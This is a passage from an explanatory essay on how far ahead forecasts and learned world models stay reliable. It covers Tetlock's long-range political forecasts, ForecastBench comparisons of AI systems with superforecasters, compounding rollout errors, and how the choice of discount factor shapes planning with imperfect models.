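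They compared the forecasts with two baselines. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case the frequency with which changes actually occurred over that period, which no one could have known in advance, so it is a demanding standard. The table gives the Brier scores:

| Question | Cases that changed | "No change" | Actual frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
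| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecast errors grew with distance in every group, but so did the baselines' errors. Relative to a baseline that always forecasts the actual frequency, the specialists' nuclear forecasts had skill of 0 at five years, about 0.7 at ten and 0.5 at 25. They had no skill at five years because almost nothing changed in that time, so a forecast of "no change" was nearly impossible to beat. On borders, skill was about a third at five and ten years and fell to 0.12 at 25. The predictable horizon was at least 25 years on both topics, since skill was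 still above zero then, though only slightly on borders.

Nuclear specialists forecast better than generalists, but border specialists did no better than anyone else. For countries that did go nuclear within 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72%, and for those that didn't, 9%. Generalists gave 52% and 13%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, reports that the nuclear specialists' lead over the generalists widened as the forecasts looked further ahead, and that their AUC at 25 years was 0.97. Even on the easiest border task, forecasting five years ahead, the AUC was 0.86.

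Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the errors and extended it. It projects that the forecasters would do no better than answering 50% to every question after just over 50 years on borders, but would still do better after 100 years on nuclear status. These projections probably overstate how far ahead the forecasters have skill, because answering 50% is a poor baseline for rare events. Always answering 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25. Someone who knows only the base rate never does worse than that on average and usually does much better, so the forecasters would stop beating that baseline sooner.

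### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the questions that anyone has been able to score. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute that issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites (for example, whether the United States would record 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before January 2026). Software generates the other half from public data (for example, whether riots in the Philippines would rise above their recent average).

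The Institute polled superforecasters and members of the public in July 2024, and has compared new AI systems with them ever since. The figures below are Brier scores. The first-round scores come from *Foresight Arena* (2026), and the 2025 scores come from Bastani and colleagues. Those in the last row are converted from figures in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data.

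| ForecastBench results | Best AI system | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2024 | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| October 2025 | 0.101 | 0.081 | 22nd in the ranking |
| August 2026, market questions only | 0.055 | 0.060 | – |

The later rows adjust for question difficulty, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. The public's typical forecast fell from second place to 22nd in a year.

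In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September, according to the Hindustan Times, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which hundreds of entrants forecast events over a few months.

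Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with date from 2024. The human sample is also small. Dominus counts 39 superforecasters who forecast on a single day, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The Institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, likens the recent tournament results to exhibition matches but still considers the machines close to human performance. The age of the human forecasts can't explain the Metaculus results, though, because the people in that contest were forecasting at the same time as the machines.

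Some of this accuracy may come from market prices rather than the forecasters' own judgment. On market questions, ForecastBench shows tournament entrants the current market price, and the superforecasters saw it too. Dominus calculates that copying that price would earn a Brier score of about 0.085. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to beat it, and with so many entries, chance could produce two results that good. Half of the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled.

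### What the AI scores cover

ForecastBench has data questions at eight distances, which a ForecastBench presentation (2025) lists as 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days and 3, 5 and 10 years. The first round was in July 2024, so no three-year forecast can be scored before July 2027, and the first ten-year answers are due in 2034. Every score on a data question so far therefore comes from a forecast at most one year ahead. Market questions can have later deadlines, but those with answers have all resolved within two and a half years. The Institute's comparisons with superforecasters group scores by type of question, not by distance, so they don't show whether AI systems lose accuracy faster or slower than people within that range.

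One live test varies the forecasting distance, but only within a week. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), AI models forecast economic statistics shortly before their release and are scored against Bloomberg's consensus of professional forecasters. GPT-5 was close to the consensus on both its last forecast and its typical forecast a day before release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close on its last forecast, but its typical day-ahead forecast did worse than a standard statistical extrapolation. Because this small change in distance altered the ranking, a ranking at three months may not hold at ten years.

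There is no record of this kind for AI forecasts five or more years ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) calls Tetlock's 25-year study the one bright spot in research on long-term forecasts, but adds that the study is evidence only about humans.

A planner has to forecast what will happen if it does one thing or another. The same article reports that about a year earlier the Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind superforecasters on these questions. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. For example, if a weakening economy turns voters against the government, a forecaster may correctly say that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins the next election, even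 though electing the opposition wouldn't cause it. To measure how well AI systems handle conditional questions, the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

### Why long-range records are weak

The 25-year nuclear results rest on only three changes in status, by India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Because forecasters answered questions about most countries in both 1988 and 1997 and over three time horizons, those three changes became ten "yes" outcomes among 126 scored combinations, and Pakistan alone supplied five. The changes weren't independent either, since Pakistan tested its weapons in response to India's tests. A forecaster who understood their rivalry got credit for it many times. The study's statistical tests treat the 126 combinations as separate evidence, so they make the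 specialists' advantage look more certain than it is.

Larger question sets have a milder form of the same problem. A stock market crash would resolve hundreds of ForecastBench's questions about share prices the same way, so a thousand resolved questions can amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

The choice of questions also affects the results. Tetlock and colleagues picked slow-moving variables to give forecasters a chance, and they acknowledge that sceptics can object to this. They left out questions that would have been too easy, such as those about countries like Iceland, and hopeless ones, such as who would be US president in 25 years. A forecasting horizon measured on such questions can't be generalised to all of politics.

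Technology forecasts are hard to score, partly because of their wording. Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts of ten years or more that could be scored, and found many too vague. For example, a 1964 forecast said that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether the internet made this true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. Few of the forecasts included probabilities, and most had no baseline to compare them with. The forecasts precise enough to check tend to be about things that governments already count, such as population or cars' fuel use, and these often change slowly. A record limited to checkable forecasts therefore probably makes the future look more predictable than it is.

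Muehlhauser also commissioned a study of how accurate past long-range forecasts were, with a target of at least 400 forecasts. The evaluators treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The evaluators marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

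A new benchmark also has a bias that fades only with time. For example, ForecastBench's question about whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Until such deadlines pass, the long questions with known answers will include too many surprises and too few cases in which nothing happened.

An AI system can be tested quickly on events that have already taken place, but a model trained on text written after an event may remember the answer. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu point out that for events before the end of a model's training data, nobody can tell forecasting from recall. Web searches can also leak answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasting, describes a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65%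 of the search results. If each forecast drew on 30 results and the leaks were spread evenly, about 39% of the forecasts would have had at least one leak. The system's lead of 0.003 is so small that a few leaked answers could account for it. The developers also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

A fair 25-year backtest would need a model with no knowledge of the past 25 years. Astral Codex Ten calls this the dream experiment.

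### Slow trends and singular events

The best long-range results come from forecasting nuclear proliferation, where change is rare and its causes are visible years ahead because weapons take a long time to build. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could do well by asking a few questions about a country, such as whether it has an active weapons programme, whether it feels that its existence is under threat, and whether alliances, sanctions or aid could persuade it to stop. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea tested one in 2006, nine years after the forecast.

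Border changes have slow causes too, but their timing and outcome depend more on particular crises. On those questions, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast, and specialists had no advantage. Both sets of questions asked whether something would happen by a certain date, which is easier than predicting when it will happen.

Forecasting from a base rate works badly when a trend departs from its past pattern. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Some experts reply that AI abilities tend to advance together, so the many misses may amount to a single mistake counted repeatedly.

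Forecasts of events that have happened once or never have almost no record to be scored against. We can still check whether they are consistent with each other, though consistent forecasts can be wrong. The 1997 forecasters also gave probabilities for the use of nuclear weapons in combat. Nuclear specialists' estimates averaged 5% over ten years and 40% over a hundred, while generalists' averaged 13% and 42%. If the risk is constant, a 5% chance per decade gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% over a century, which matches the specialists' answer. A 13% chance per decade gives 75%, far above the generalists' 42%. Averages over people who disagree needn't match exactly, but this gap is large.

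The specialists scored better than the generalists because they gave nuclear war a lower probability and none occurred in the first 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues calculated how the scores would have changed if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' average Brier score (lower is better) over the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the generalists. Because a single war would have reversed the ranking, 25 years without one aren't enough to tell whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

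## How far ahead should an agent plan with a learned model?

A planner can't set aside questions about the distant future as easily as a forecaster can, because today's action will affect that future whether or not anyone can predict how. The bass manager's formula predicts worse than the long-run average from the fourth year on, yet this year's quota still affects the stock in year ten. The manager can only choose how much weight to give the formula's later forecasts.

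Any agent that learns its world model from data must choose how much weight to give later forecasts. Giving them less weight can improve even its long-run results, but it can also make the agent miss things that only planning further ahead would reveal, including reasons to improve its model.

### How one-step errors compound

A learned model usually predicts one step ahead. To look further, the agent feeds each prediction back into the model, as the AI weather models do, producing a sequence of predictions called a *rollout*. The model was trained on real states, but from the second step on, its inputs are its own predictions.

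*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows how badly planning with a learned model can fail in a small video game called Shooter. A spaceship fires at three targets, each with a white bullseye that slides back and forth. Each bullet fired subtracts 1 point, and a hit adds at least 10. The model predicts each pixel of the next image from the current image alone. When a bullseye is in the middle of its target, a single image doesn't show which way it is moving, so the model often gets its next position wrong, though it can predict everything else perfectly.

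This flaw disrupts planning, even though the ship can score without hitting a bullseye. A misplaced bullseye creates an image that the game never produces, so the model was never trained on one. Its next prediction is therefore worse, and the errors grow with each step. Within a few steps whole targets disappear, and an agent that plans with this model finds little value in shooting, although no model of the same type has a lower one-step error.

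Another model of that type makes exactly the same mistakes on real images, but when it receives a garbled image it predicts a sensible one. It is useful for planning, although the two models would score the same on a test of one-step accuracy. Talvitie trains such a model by running it alongside the game with the same actions and teaching it to predict the game's next real image from its own garbled one. This works when the game involves no chance. When chance is involved, the training can count even a perfect model's correct predictions as errors. For example, a coin might land heads in the real run and tails in the model's run, and then stay as it fell. The perfect model, given tails, predicts tails, but the training counts that as an error because the real coin shows heads.

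### The bound on value error

How much can such errors distort an agent's estimate of a policy's value? Suppose the model goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. After t steps, the chance that the rollout has gone wrong somewhere is at most tε. In the worst case, every predicted reward after a mistake is off by 1. The expected error at step t is then at most tε, and adding these up with the usual discount weights gives

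value error ≤ ε(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = εγ/(1 − γ)².

The bound contains the square of the horizon 1/(1 − γ), because both rewards and mistakes add up over the whole horizon. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 90ε, and at γ = 0.99 it is 9,900ε, or 110 times as large. If ε is 1%, the estimate could be off by 0.9 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, and by 99 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99.

That is pessimistic. A rollout can have only one first mistake, and accounting for this exactly lowers the 99 to about 50. Many mistakes also do no lasting harm, as with the model that recovers from garbled images.

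In another respect, the simple bound is too optimistic, because it treats ε as fixed. Janner, Fu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form in *When to Trust Your Model*, with additional terms for how far the agent's policy has moved from the one that collected the data. A new policy leads the agent to new states, where the model has had less training data. The agent also looks for the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan can rank highest because the model overestimates its value. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) call this planner overfitting in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

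### Errors that more data can't remove

More data reduces parameter uncertainty, but not the error that remains when no model the agent can learn has the right form. Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) call this error *model inadequacy* in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Both the bass formula without herring and the Shooter model, which uses one image when it needs two, have this error.

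Talvitie and colleagues built a small game to isolate the problem. An agent walks along a hallway towards a prize ten steps to the right, and each step right gives a reward of -1. A status light changes between three levels of brightness in a fixed pattern. The agent wins if it arrives as the light reaches full brightness. Two prize lights then come on, and each further step right gives a reward of 3. Nothing in the game is random, but the status light's next level depends on its last two levels, and the agent's model predicts from the current level alone. Its best possible prediction is therefore that each prize light has a one-in-three chance of coming on. The model also treats the two lights as independent, so its estimated chance of winning is one in nine.

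Agents that planned with models of this sort did not learn good policies, while an agent with no model did. Shortening the rollouts from five steps to two barely helped, even though only one step of a two-step rollout comes from the model, because the model is wrong about the step that matters most. More data wouldn't help either, since one in nine is the estimate the model would converge to with unlimited training.

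### A shorter horizon than the one that counts

Parameter uncertainty is the better-understood case. Jiang and colleagues analysed it using separate discount factors for evaluation and planning. The *evaluation* discount factor, γeval, is set by the problem. The agent plans with the *guidance* discount factor, γ, which can range from 0 to γeval. It estimates a model from its data, finds the policy that is best in that model under γ, and follows it in the real environment. Its *planning loss* is the largest gap, across starting states, between the value of the best possible policy and the value of its own policy, both measured in the real environment under γeval.

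If the model were perfect, the only reason to choose a γ below γeval would be to save computing time. An estimated model adds a second reason, which Jiang and colleagues set out in two theorems.

Their first theorem concerns how many policies could be optimal when the rewards are fixed but the transition rule could be anything. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, which is to take the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, the set of possible optimal policies gains members and loses none. For example, suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5 under some transition rule. Consider a new rule under which, at each step, the state stays the same with probability about 0.89 and otherwise follows the original rule. An agent with γ = 0.9 ranks policies under the new rule exactly as an agent with γ = 0.5 ranks them under the original, so the policy is also optimal at γ = 0.9 under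 the new rule.

For γ close enough to 1, there are at least |A|^(|S| − 2) candidate policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are candidates. For each of these 256, the proof constructs a world where the policy's actions lead to the most rewarding state and any other action leads to a slightly worse state that the agent never leaves.

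When data are scarce, comparing more candidate policies makes it more likely that a poor one will look best, because each policy's estimated value depends partly on chance. This is overfitting, the same problem that occurs when a curve with too many adjustable parameters fits the noise in a small sample.

The second theorem turns this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is no more than

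Rmax(γeval − γ)/((1 − γeval)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/2n),

where Rmax is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The part before the plus sign is the cost of short-sightedness, which shrinks as γ rises towards γeval. The part after it is the cost of model error. It grows with γ, both through the squared horizon and through the number of candidates, and shrinks as data accumulate.

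With Rmax = 1 and γeval = 0.99, the loss from short-sightedness is the evaluation horizon minus the planning horizon, which is 100 − 2 = 98 at γ = 0.5 and 100 − 10 = 90 at γ = 0.9. The table adds the loss from model error for 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05. For simplicity, it counts all 1,024 policies as candidates in every row.

| Guidance γ | Cost of short-sightedness | Cost of model error, n = 50 | Cost of model error, n = 1,000,000 |
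|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.7 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 74 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 7,400 | 52 |

With 50 samples the total is lowest at γ = 0, and with a million it is lowest at γ = 0.99. But no policy here can be worth more than 100, so the loss can't exceed 100, and a guarantee that it will stay below 164 adds no information. The theorem describes the shape of the trade-off but doesn't give a usable figure for the loss. Arumugam and colleagues plotted the bound for random problems of this size and found that it was lowest at the full horizon only above about 900,000 samples.

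### What happened in the random problems

Actual losses are much smaller than the bound. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, where each action could lead to any of five states and γeval was 0.99. For each problem, they simulated agents that had seen 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten random actions, with 1,000 data sets for each amount. They measured the actual loss for guidance discount factors from 0 to 0.99.

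The loss was typically U-shaped and lowest at an intermediate γ. More data raised the best γ, both on average and in almost all of the individual problems. The average best γ never exceeded about 0.65, so agents evaluated over roughly 100 steps did best, on average, when they planned about three steps ahead or less.

The best horizon is this short partly because of the problems tested. Every action moves the agent at random to one of half the states, so the effects of one choice soon fade and planning further ahead gains little. The general pattern is more robust than the exact figure. Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the U-shape, and got nearly its mirror image when they kept γ fixed and made the planner assume that the agent would sometimes act at random. Both shortening the horizon and assuming random actions stop the agent from fitting its plan too closely to the model.

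Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a planner that had a correct model but only enough time to sample some of the possible futures. An intermediate search depth did best whether the planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures per decision, and simulating more futures made a deeper search worthwhile.

An agent can't measure its real loss in advance, so it needs another way to choose γ. Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation, learning a policy from one part of the data and testing it on a model built from the rest. In their experiments, this did almost as well as the best fixed γ at every amount of data. It wouldn't help the bass manager much, though, because a test model that also lacks herring won't reveal the mistakes caused by leaving herring out.

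*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to an agent that faces a series of related tasks. The agent uses what it learned in earlier tasks to start each new one with a better model, so it can plan further ahead even with few observations of the new task. The paper proposes discount factors that increase slowly as the agent gains experience.

All of this assumes that the model's error disappears with enough data. If the model has the wrong form, some error ε per step always remains. Replacing the sampling error with a fixed ε makes the bound roughly 100 − H + 2εH², where H is the horizon 1/(1 − γ). The bound is lowest at H = 1/(4ε). A permanent error of 1% per step would put the best horizon at 25 steps, and more data would not lengthen it. That figure is no more reliable than the others from this bound, but in principle a model of the wrong form does limit how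 far ahead it is useful to plan. Before Jiang and colleagues, Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer had shown that a short horizon can reduce the loss from approximation errors.

### Hidden state

Lefebvre and Durand ask how the best planning horizon changes when the agent can't fully observe its environment. They start from the *Blackwell discount factor*, the value of γ above which the best policy no longer changes. Planning with a larger γ gains nothing and exposes the agent to more model error.

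The planning loss has two parts. *Bias* is what an agent would lose by planning with a smaller γ even if its model were right. *Variance* is the additional loss from planning with an estimated model, and it falls towards zero as data accumulate. Both parts are small when the agent's actions have little effect on which state comes next, and when it matters little which state the agent is in. For example, a system that recommends films can use γ = 0 without loss if today's recommendation doesn't change what the viewer will want tomorrow.

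Lefebvre and Durand prove that hiding part of the state weakens the agent's control over what it observes next, and argue that the bias should usually fall as a result. Their theory of hidden state doesn't cover the variance.

To test the idea, they generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states, then merged states so that the agent received only 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 distinct observations. The more states they merged, the lower the Blackwell discount factor tended to be. When every state produced the same observation, γ = 0 was always enough. Throughout, the bias averaged only a few per cent of the attainable value, even for very short-sighted agents.

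These agents respond only to their latest observation, and the experiment measures their bias against the best policy of that kind. They lose less from a short horizon largely because even their best policy achieves less. An agent with a memory could do better, just as the bass manager could by keeping old surveys.

In a second experiment, Lefebvre and Durand trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with random noise added to the sensors. These agents learned a policy without a world model. When the sensors were accurate, the longest horizon they tried (a discount factor of 0.98) did best. With mild noise, some shorter horizons did better than long ones, and with heavy noise, no agent learned the task.

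### Ways to use a faulty model

Lowering γ reduces the weight of all distant rewards, even those the model predicts well. Researchers have tried several ways to limit the model's influence without changing the agent's goals.

One approach is to keep rollouts short and start them from real states. In 2019 Janner and colleagues trained simulated robots on tasks 1,000 steps long. Their method repeatedly picks a state the robot has visited, simulates a few steps from there, and adds the result to the training data. The model never has to predict far ahead, but the agent still optimizes for reward over the whole task, because it learns a separate estimate of the total reward to expect from each state.

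On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule began with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps as the model improved. Keeping them at one step preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the robot to learn effectively. On a four-legged robot, the method performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. The first bound that Janner and colleagues derived for short rollouts had not predicted this success. Taken literally, it implies that the best length is zero, and they could justify using the model only after measuring how accurate it remained under new policies.

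A model can also be accurate in some states and inaccurate in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) therefore varies rollout length by state. The agent compares its predictions with what actually happened and learns how much error would build up from each state over each possible rollout length. It learns this the same way it learns to predict future reward, with prediction error in place of reward. Where it expects a lot of error, it gives long rollouts little weight. The method was tested in a four-room maze with a model that was perfect in three rooms and entirely wrong in the fourth. Planning with a fixed rollout length failed there, while the adaptive agent learned faster than agents that always or never used the model.

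An agent that uses its model selectively needs a warning sign that works even when it can't check the prediction. Disagreement among several models trained on the same data is a common one. It reveals a shortage of data but can miss model inadequacy, because with enough training all the models converge on the same wrong answer. Talvitie and colleagues looked for a better sign in the hallway game. A model that lacks a relevant variable represents the unexplained variation as noise, so a wide spread in its predictions can reveal that a variable is missing.

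That spread was hard to measure properly. When the agent distrusted any uncertain prediction of the next state, the constantly changing status light made it distrust nearly everything, and it did no better than an agent without a model. Sampling 40 rollouts and comparing their predicted rewards worked well in the original game. But in a version with ten prize lights instead of two, the chance of winning under the model was 1 in 59,049. Almost no sampled rollout included a win, so the rollouts had similar predicted rewards and the agent trusted them when it shouldn't have. Talvitie and colleagues then had the agent calculate the highest and lowest rewards possible under the model, however improbable, and found that this reliably supported selective planning. The method still works only if the missing variable has affected the recorded data. If herring were plentiful in every year on record,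 the predictions of a bass-only model would have no unusual spread.

Another way to avoid compounding errors is to predict several steps ahead in a single jump, so that the model never takes its own output as input. This may be one reason why the daily version of Pangu-Weather stays accurate for longer than the hourly one. This approach is harder for a planner, because the result depends on all the actions taken along the way. With two possible actions and a ten-step jump, the model has 1,024 action sequences to learn about.

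A simpler method is *replanning*, in which the agent plans several steps ahead, takes only the first action, observes what happens, and plans again. Each new plan starts from a real observation, so errors don't carry over from one plan to the next. But a systematic fault in the model will affect every new plan. The agents in the hallway game failed even though they made a new choice at every step.

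By 2026 some of these ideas had reached agents built on large language models. Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Eureka* that an agent on a long research task can't rely on a complete plan written at the start, since early results may change which later steps make sense. They also argue that planning only one action at a time is wasteful, because the agent must reread its context at every step and can't run independent tasks in parallel. Their system plans a limited distance ahead and revises the plan as results arrive.

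There is no settled practice for choosing the discount factor γ. Lefebvre and Durand wrote in 2025 that newcomers to the field who work in simulations tend to copy the large discount factors used in Atari research, while real-world applications, where data are scarce, often use γ = 0. Neither choice is based on an estimate of how far ahead the model can be trusted.

### When a short horizon costs more than it saves

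Some plans yield a positive reward only after a delay. In a simpler hallway, each of the first ten steps gives a reward of −1, and every step after that gives 3, forever. The walk has a positive value if 4γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which requires a γ above 0.87. An agent that plans with γ = 0.8 to protect itself from model error will stay where it is and miss a walk whose value at γeval = 0.99 is about 260.

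A short planning horizon does more harm when losses are irreversible. Suppose a manager can land 100 tonnes of bass a year forever, or 250 tonnes a year for five years, after which the stock is gone. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the lasting fishery is worth 1,000 tonnes and the five-year one 1,024, so the manager destroys the stock. At γ = 0.99, the values are 10,000 and 1,225, so the manager preserves it. The manager with the shorter horizon correctly foresees the collapse but still chooses it, and replanning in year six would be too late.

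In the random problems that favour short horizons, the agent lands in a random state after every move, so it can rarely do permanent damage and seldom has to give something up now for a much later gain. Fisheries can involve both, as can many of the problems for which people want long-range planning.

Some distant facts are also easier to predict than nearer ones. Nobody can say how many bass there will be in year twelve, but if the stock is gone in year five, it will still be gone in year twelve. A low discount factor gives little weight to that forecast as well as to the bad ones. The manager could instead leave γ unchanged and use the formula for the three years in which it has skill, then the best available baseline. Janner and colleagues' robots similarly use a short rollout, then a learned estimate of all later reward.

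Gathering information is another action whose benefit comes later. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) studied agents that can run tests before committing to an answer. Their diagnosis problem has four possible conditions and two tests, each of which is 80% accurate and deducts 1 point. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 50. In a second problem, the agent chooses one of four options, the best worth 10 points and the others 1 point each. It can first inspect any of them with 80% accuracy, losing half a point per inspection.

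They compared two agents, both of which know exactly how accurate the tests are. The *reward-only planner* values a test only for the reward it may lead to. The other agent minimises *expected free energy*, a quantity from a theory of perception and action called active inference. In these problems that amounts to adding a bonus for every expected reduction in uncertainty. Each figure below comes from 500 trials:

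| Problem and agent | Tests at γ = 0.9 | Correct at γ = 0.9 | Tests at γ = 0.99 | Correct at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, information bonus | 5.8 | 86% | 9.9 | 97% |
| Diagnosis, reward only | 5.9 | 88% | 5.8 | 90% |
| Four options, information bonus | 2.1 | 59% | 5.0 | 86% |
| Four options, reward only | 2.1 | 64% | 2.4 | 64% |

At γ = 0.9 the bonus made no useful difference, and the results at γ = 0.95 were similar. At γ = 0.99 the agent with the bonus ran far more tests and was right much more often, while the reward-only planner hardly changed. In a third problem, with only one kind of test available, both agents were right at least 99% of the time at every discount factor. Cooper and Velasquez call performance robust across these discount factors in their main text, but the detailed results in their appendix contradict this.

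They explain the drop by saying that a low γ cuts the horizon below the number of tests the agent needs. That fits poorly with the result at γ = 0.95, where the horizon is roughly 20 steps and about ten tests would be enough. The agents also searched only two or three steps ahead at every discount factor. The discounting of delayed rewards may explain the drop better. At γ = 0.9, a correct answer worth 10 points now is worth only 9 one step later, so each additional test loses the agent up to 1 point on top of the test's stated penalty. For an inspection with a half-point penalty, that can triple the total loss. At γ = 0.99, the added loss is at most 0.1 points.

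The same arithmetic applies to an experimental cut in the quota, which is the bass manager's best chance of discovering a fault in the formula. Suppose the cut reduces this year's catch by 100 tonnes, and what the manager learns adds 8 tonnes to every later year's catch. The later gains are worth 72 tonnes at γ = 0.9, so the manager rejects the cut, but they are worth 792 tonnes at γ = 0.99, which is enough to justify it.

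A short horizon protects an agent from a poor model but also discourages it from improving the model. The studies that favour short horizons leave out the second effect because their agents don't have to collect their own data. Jiang and colleagues supplied trajectories of random actions, and Khetarpal and colleagues assumed a simulator that provides samples of every action in every state. An agent that must collect its own data, and starts with a short horizon because it has so little, may never collect enough to justify a longer one.

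## What does the reward make an agent learn to predict?

A manager whose bonus depends only on the bass catch has a reason to learn about herring, because bass become scarce soon after herring do. If crabs neither eat bass nor are eaten by them, the manager has no reason to learn about crabs. A model that leaves out crabs will work just as well until the ministry starts paying for crabs too.

The rewards an agent trains on help determine which variables its world model includes. An agent trained for one narrow reward can ignore most of the world, but several theorems published since 2024 show that an agent able to achieve many different goals cannot. These theorems rest on assumptions that often fail under structural uncertainty.

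### Predicting only what affects the reward

To compare policies, a planning agent estimates each state's *value*, the total discounted reward it can expect from there on. The usual method starts with a rough guess and improves it repeatedly with the *Bellman update*:

new value of a state = expected reward now + γ × expected old value of the next state.

If the agent uses its model only to calculate these updates, then model errors that don't change the updates don't matter. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models *value equivalent* if they give the same updates for every policy and every value estimate in a chosen set. If every value estimate in the set depends only on bass, a model that predicts bass correctly and crabs at random is value equivalent to a perfect model.

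As the set of value estimates grows, fewer models get the updates right for all of them. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions where the agent already knows the rewards, the transition rule has 180 free numbers, nine for each of the 20 state-action pairs. Getting the updates right for one value estimate, under policies that together try every action, fixes at most 20 of them. Nine sufficiently different estimates fix all 180, leaving only the true model.

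A model with limited capacity can work better if it leaves out what doesn't affect the reward. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to match the observed transitions. In a four-room maze, a ball-catching game and balancing a pole on a cart, the value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had to be very simple.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, an earlier game-playing program from DeepMind that used this approach. MuZero turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, its hidden state. For each move it considers, it calculates a new hidden state and predicts the immediate reward, the value, and the move its own search would choose next. Training adjusts the whole system to make these predictions accurate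 over five steps, but doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the real board. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given them, and set a new record on a suite of 57 Atari games.

MuZero's model is less general than these results suggest. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that the model is poor at evaluating policies unlike those that generated its training data. MuZero can still plan with it because the search favours moves to which its policy already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those moves.

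### When the reward changes

*Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (2023) has an example with two variables. A point starts at (0, 0), and at each step the agent moves it either 1.5 units along the first axis or 5 units along the second. The training reward depends only on the first coordinate and favours keeping it at or below 2.5. The agent's model uses a single step length for both axes.

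A model trained for this reward learns a step length of about 1.5. That is right for the first axis but less than a third of the true length for the second. The error on the second axis does not reduce the agent's reward.

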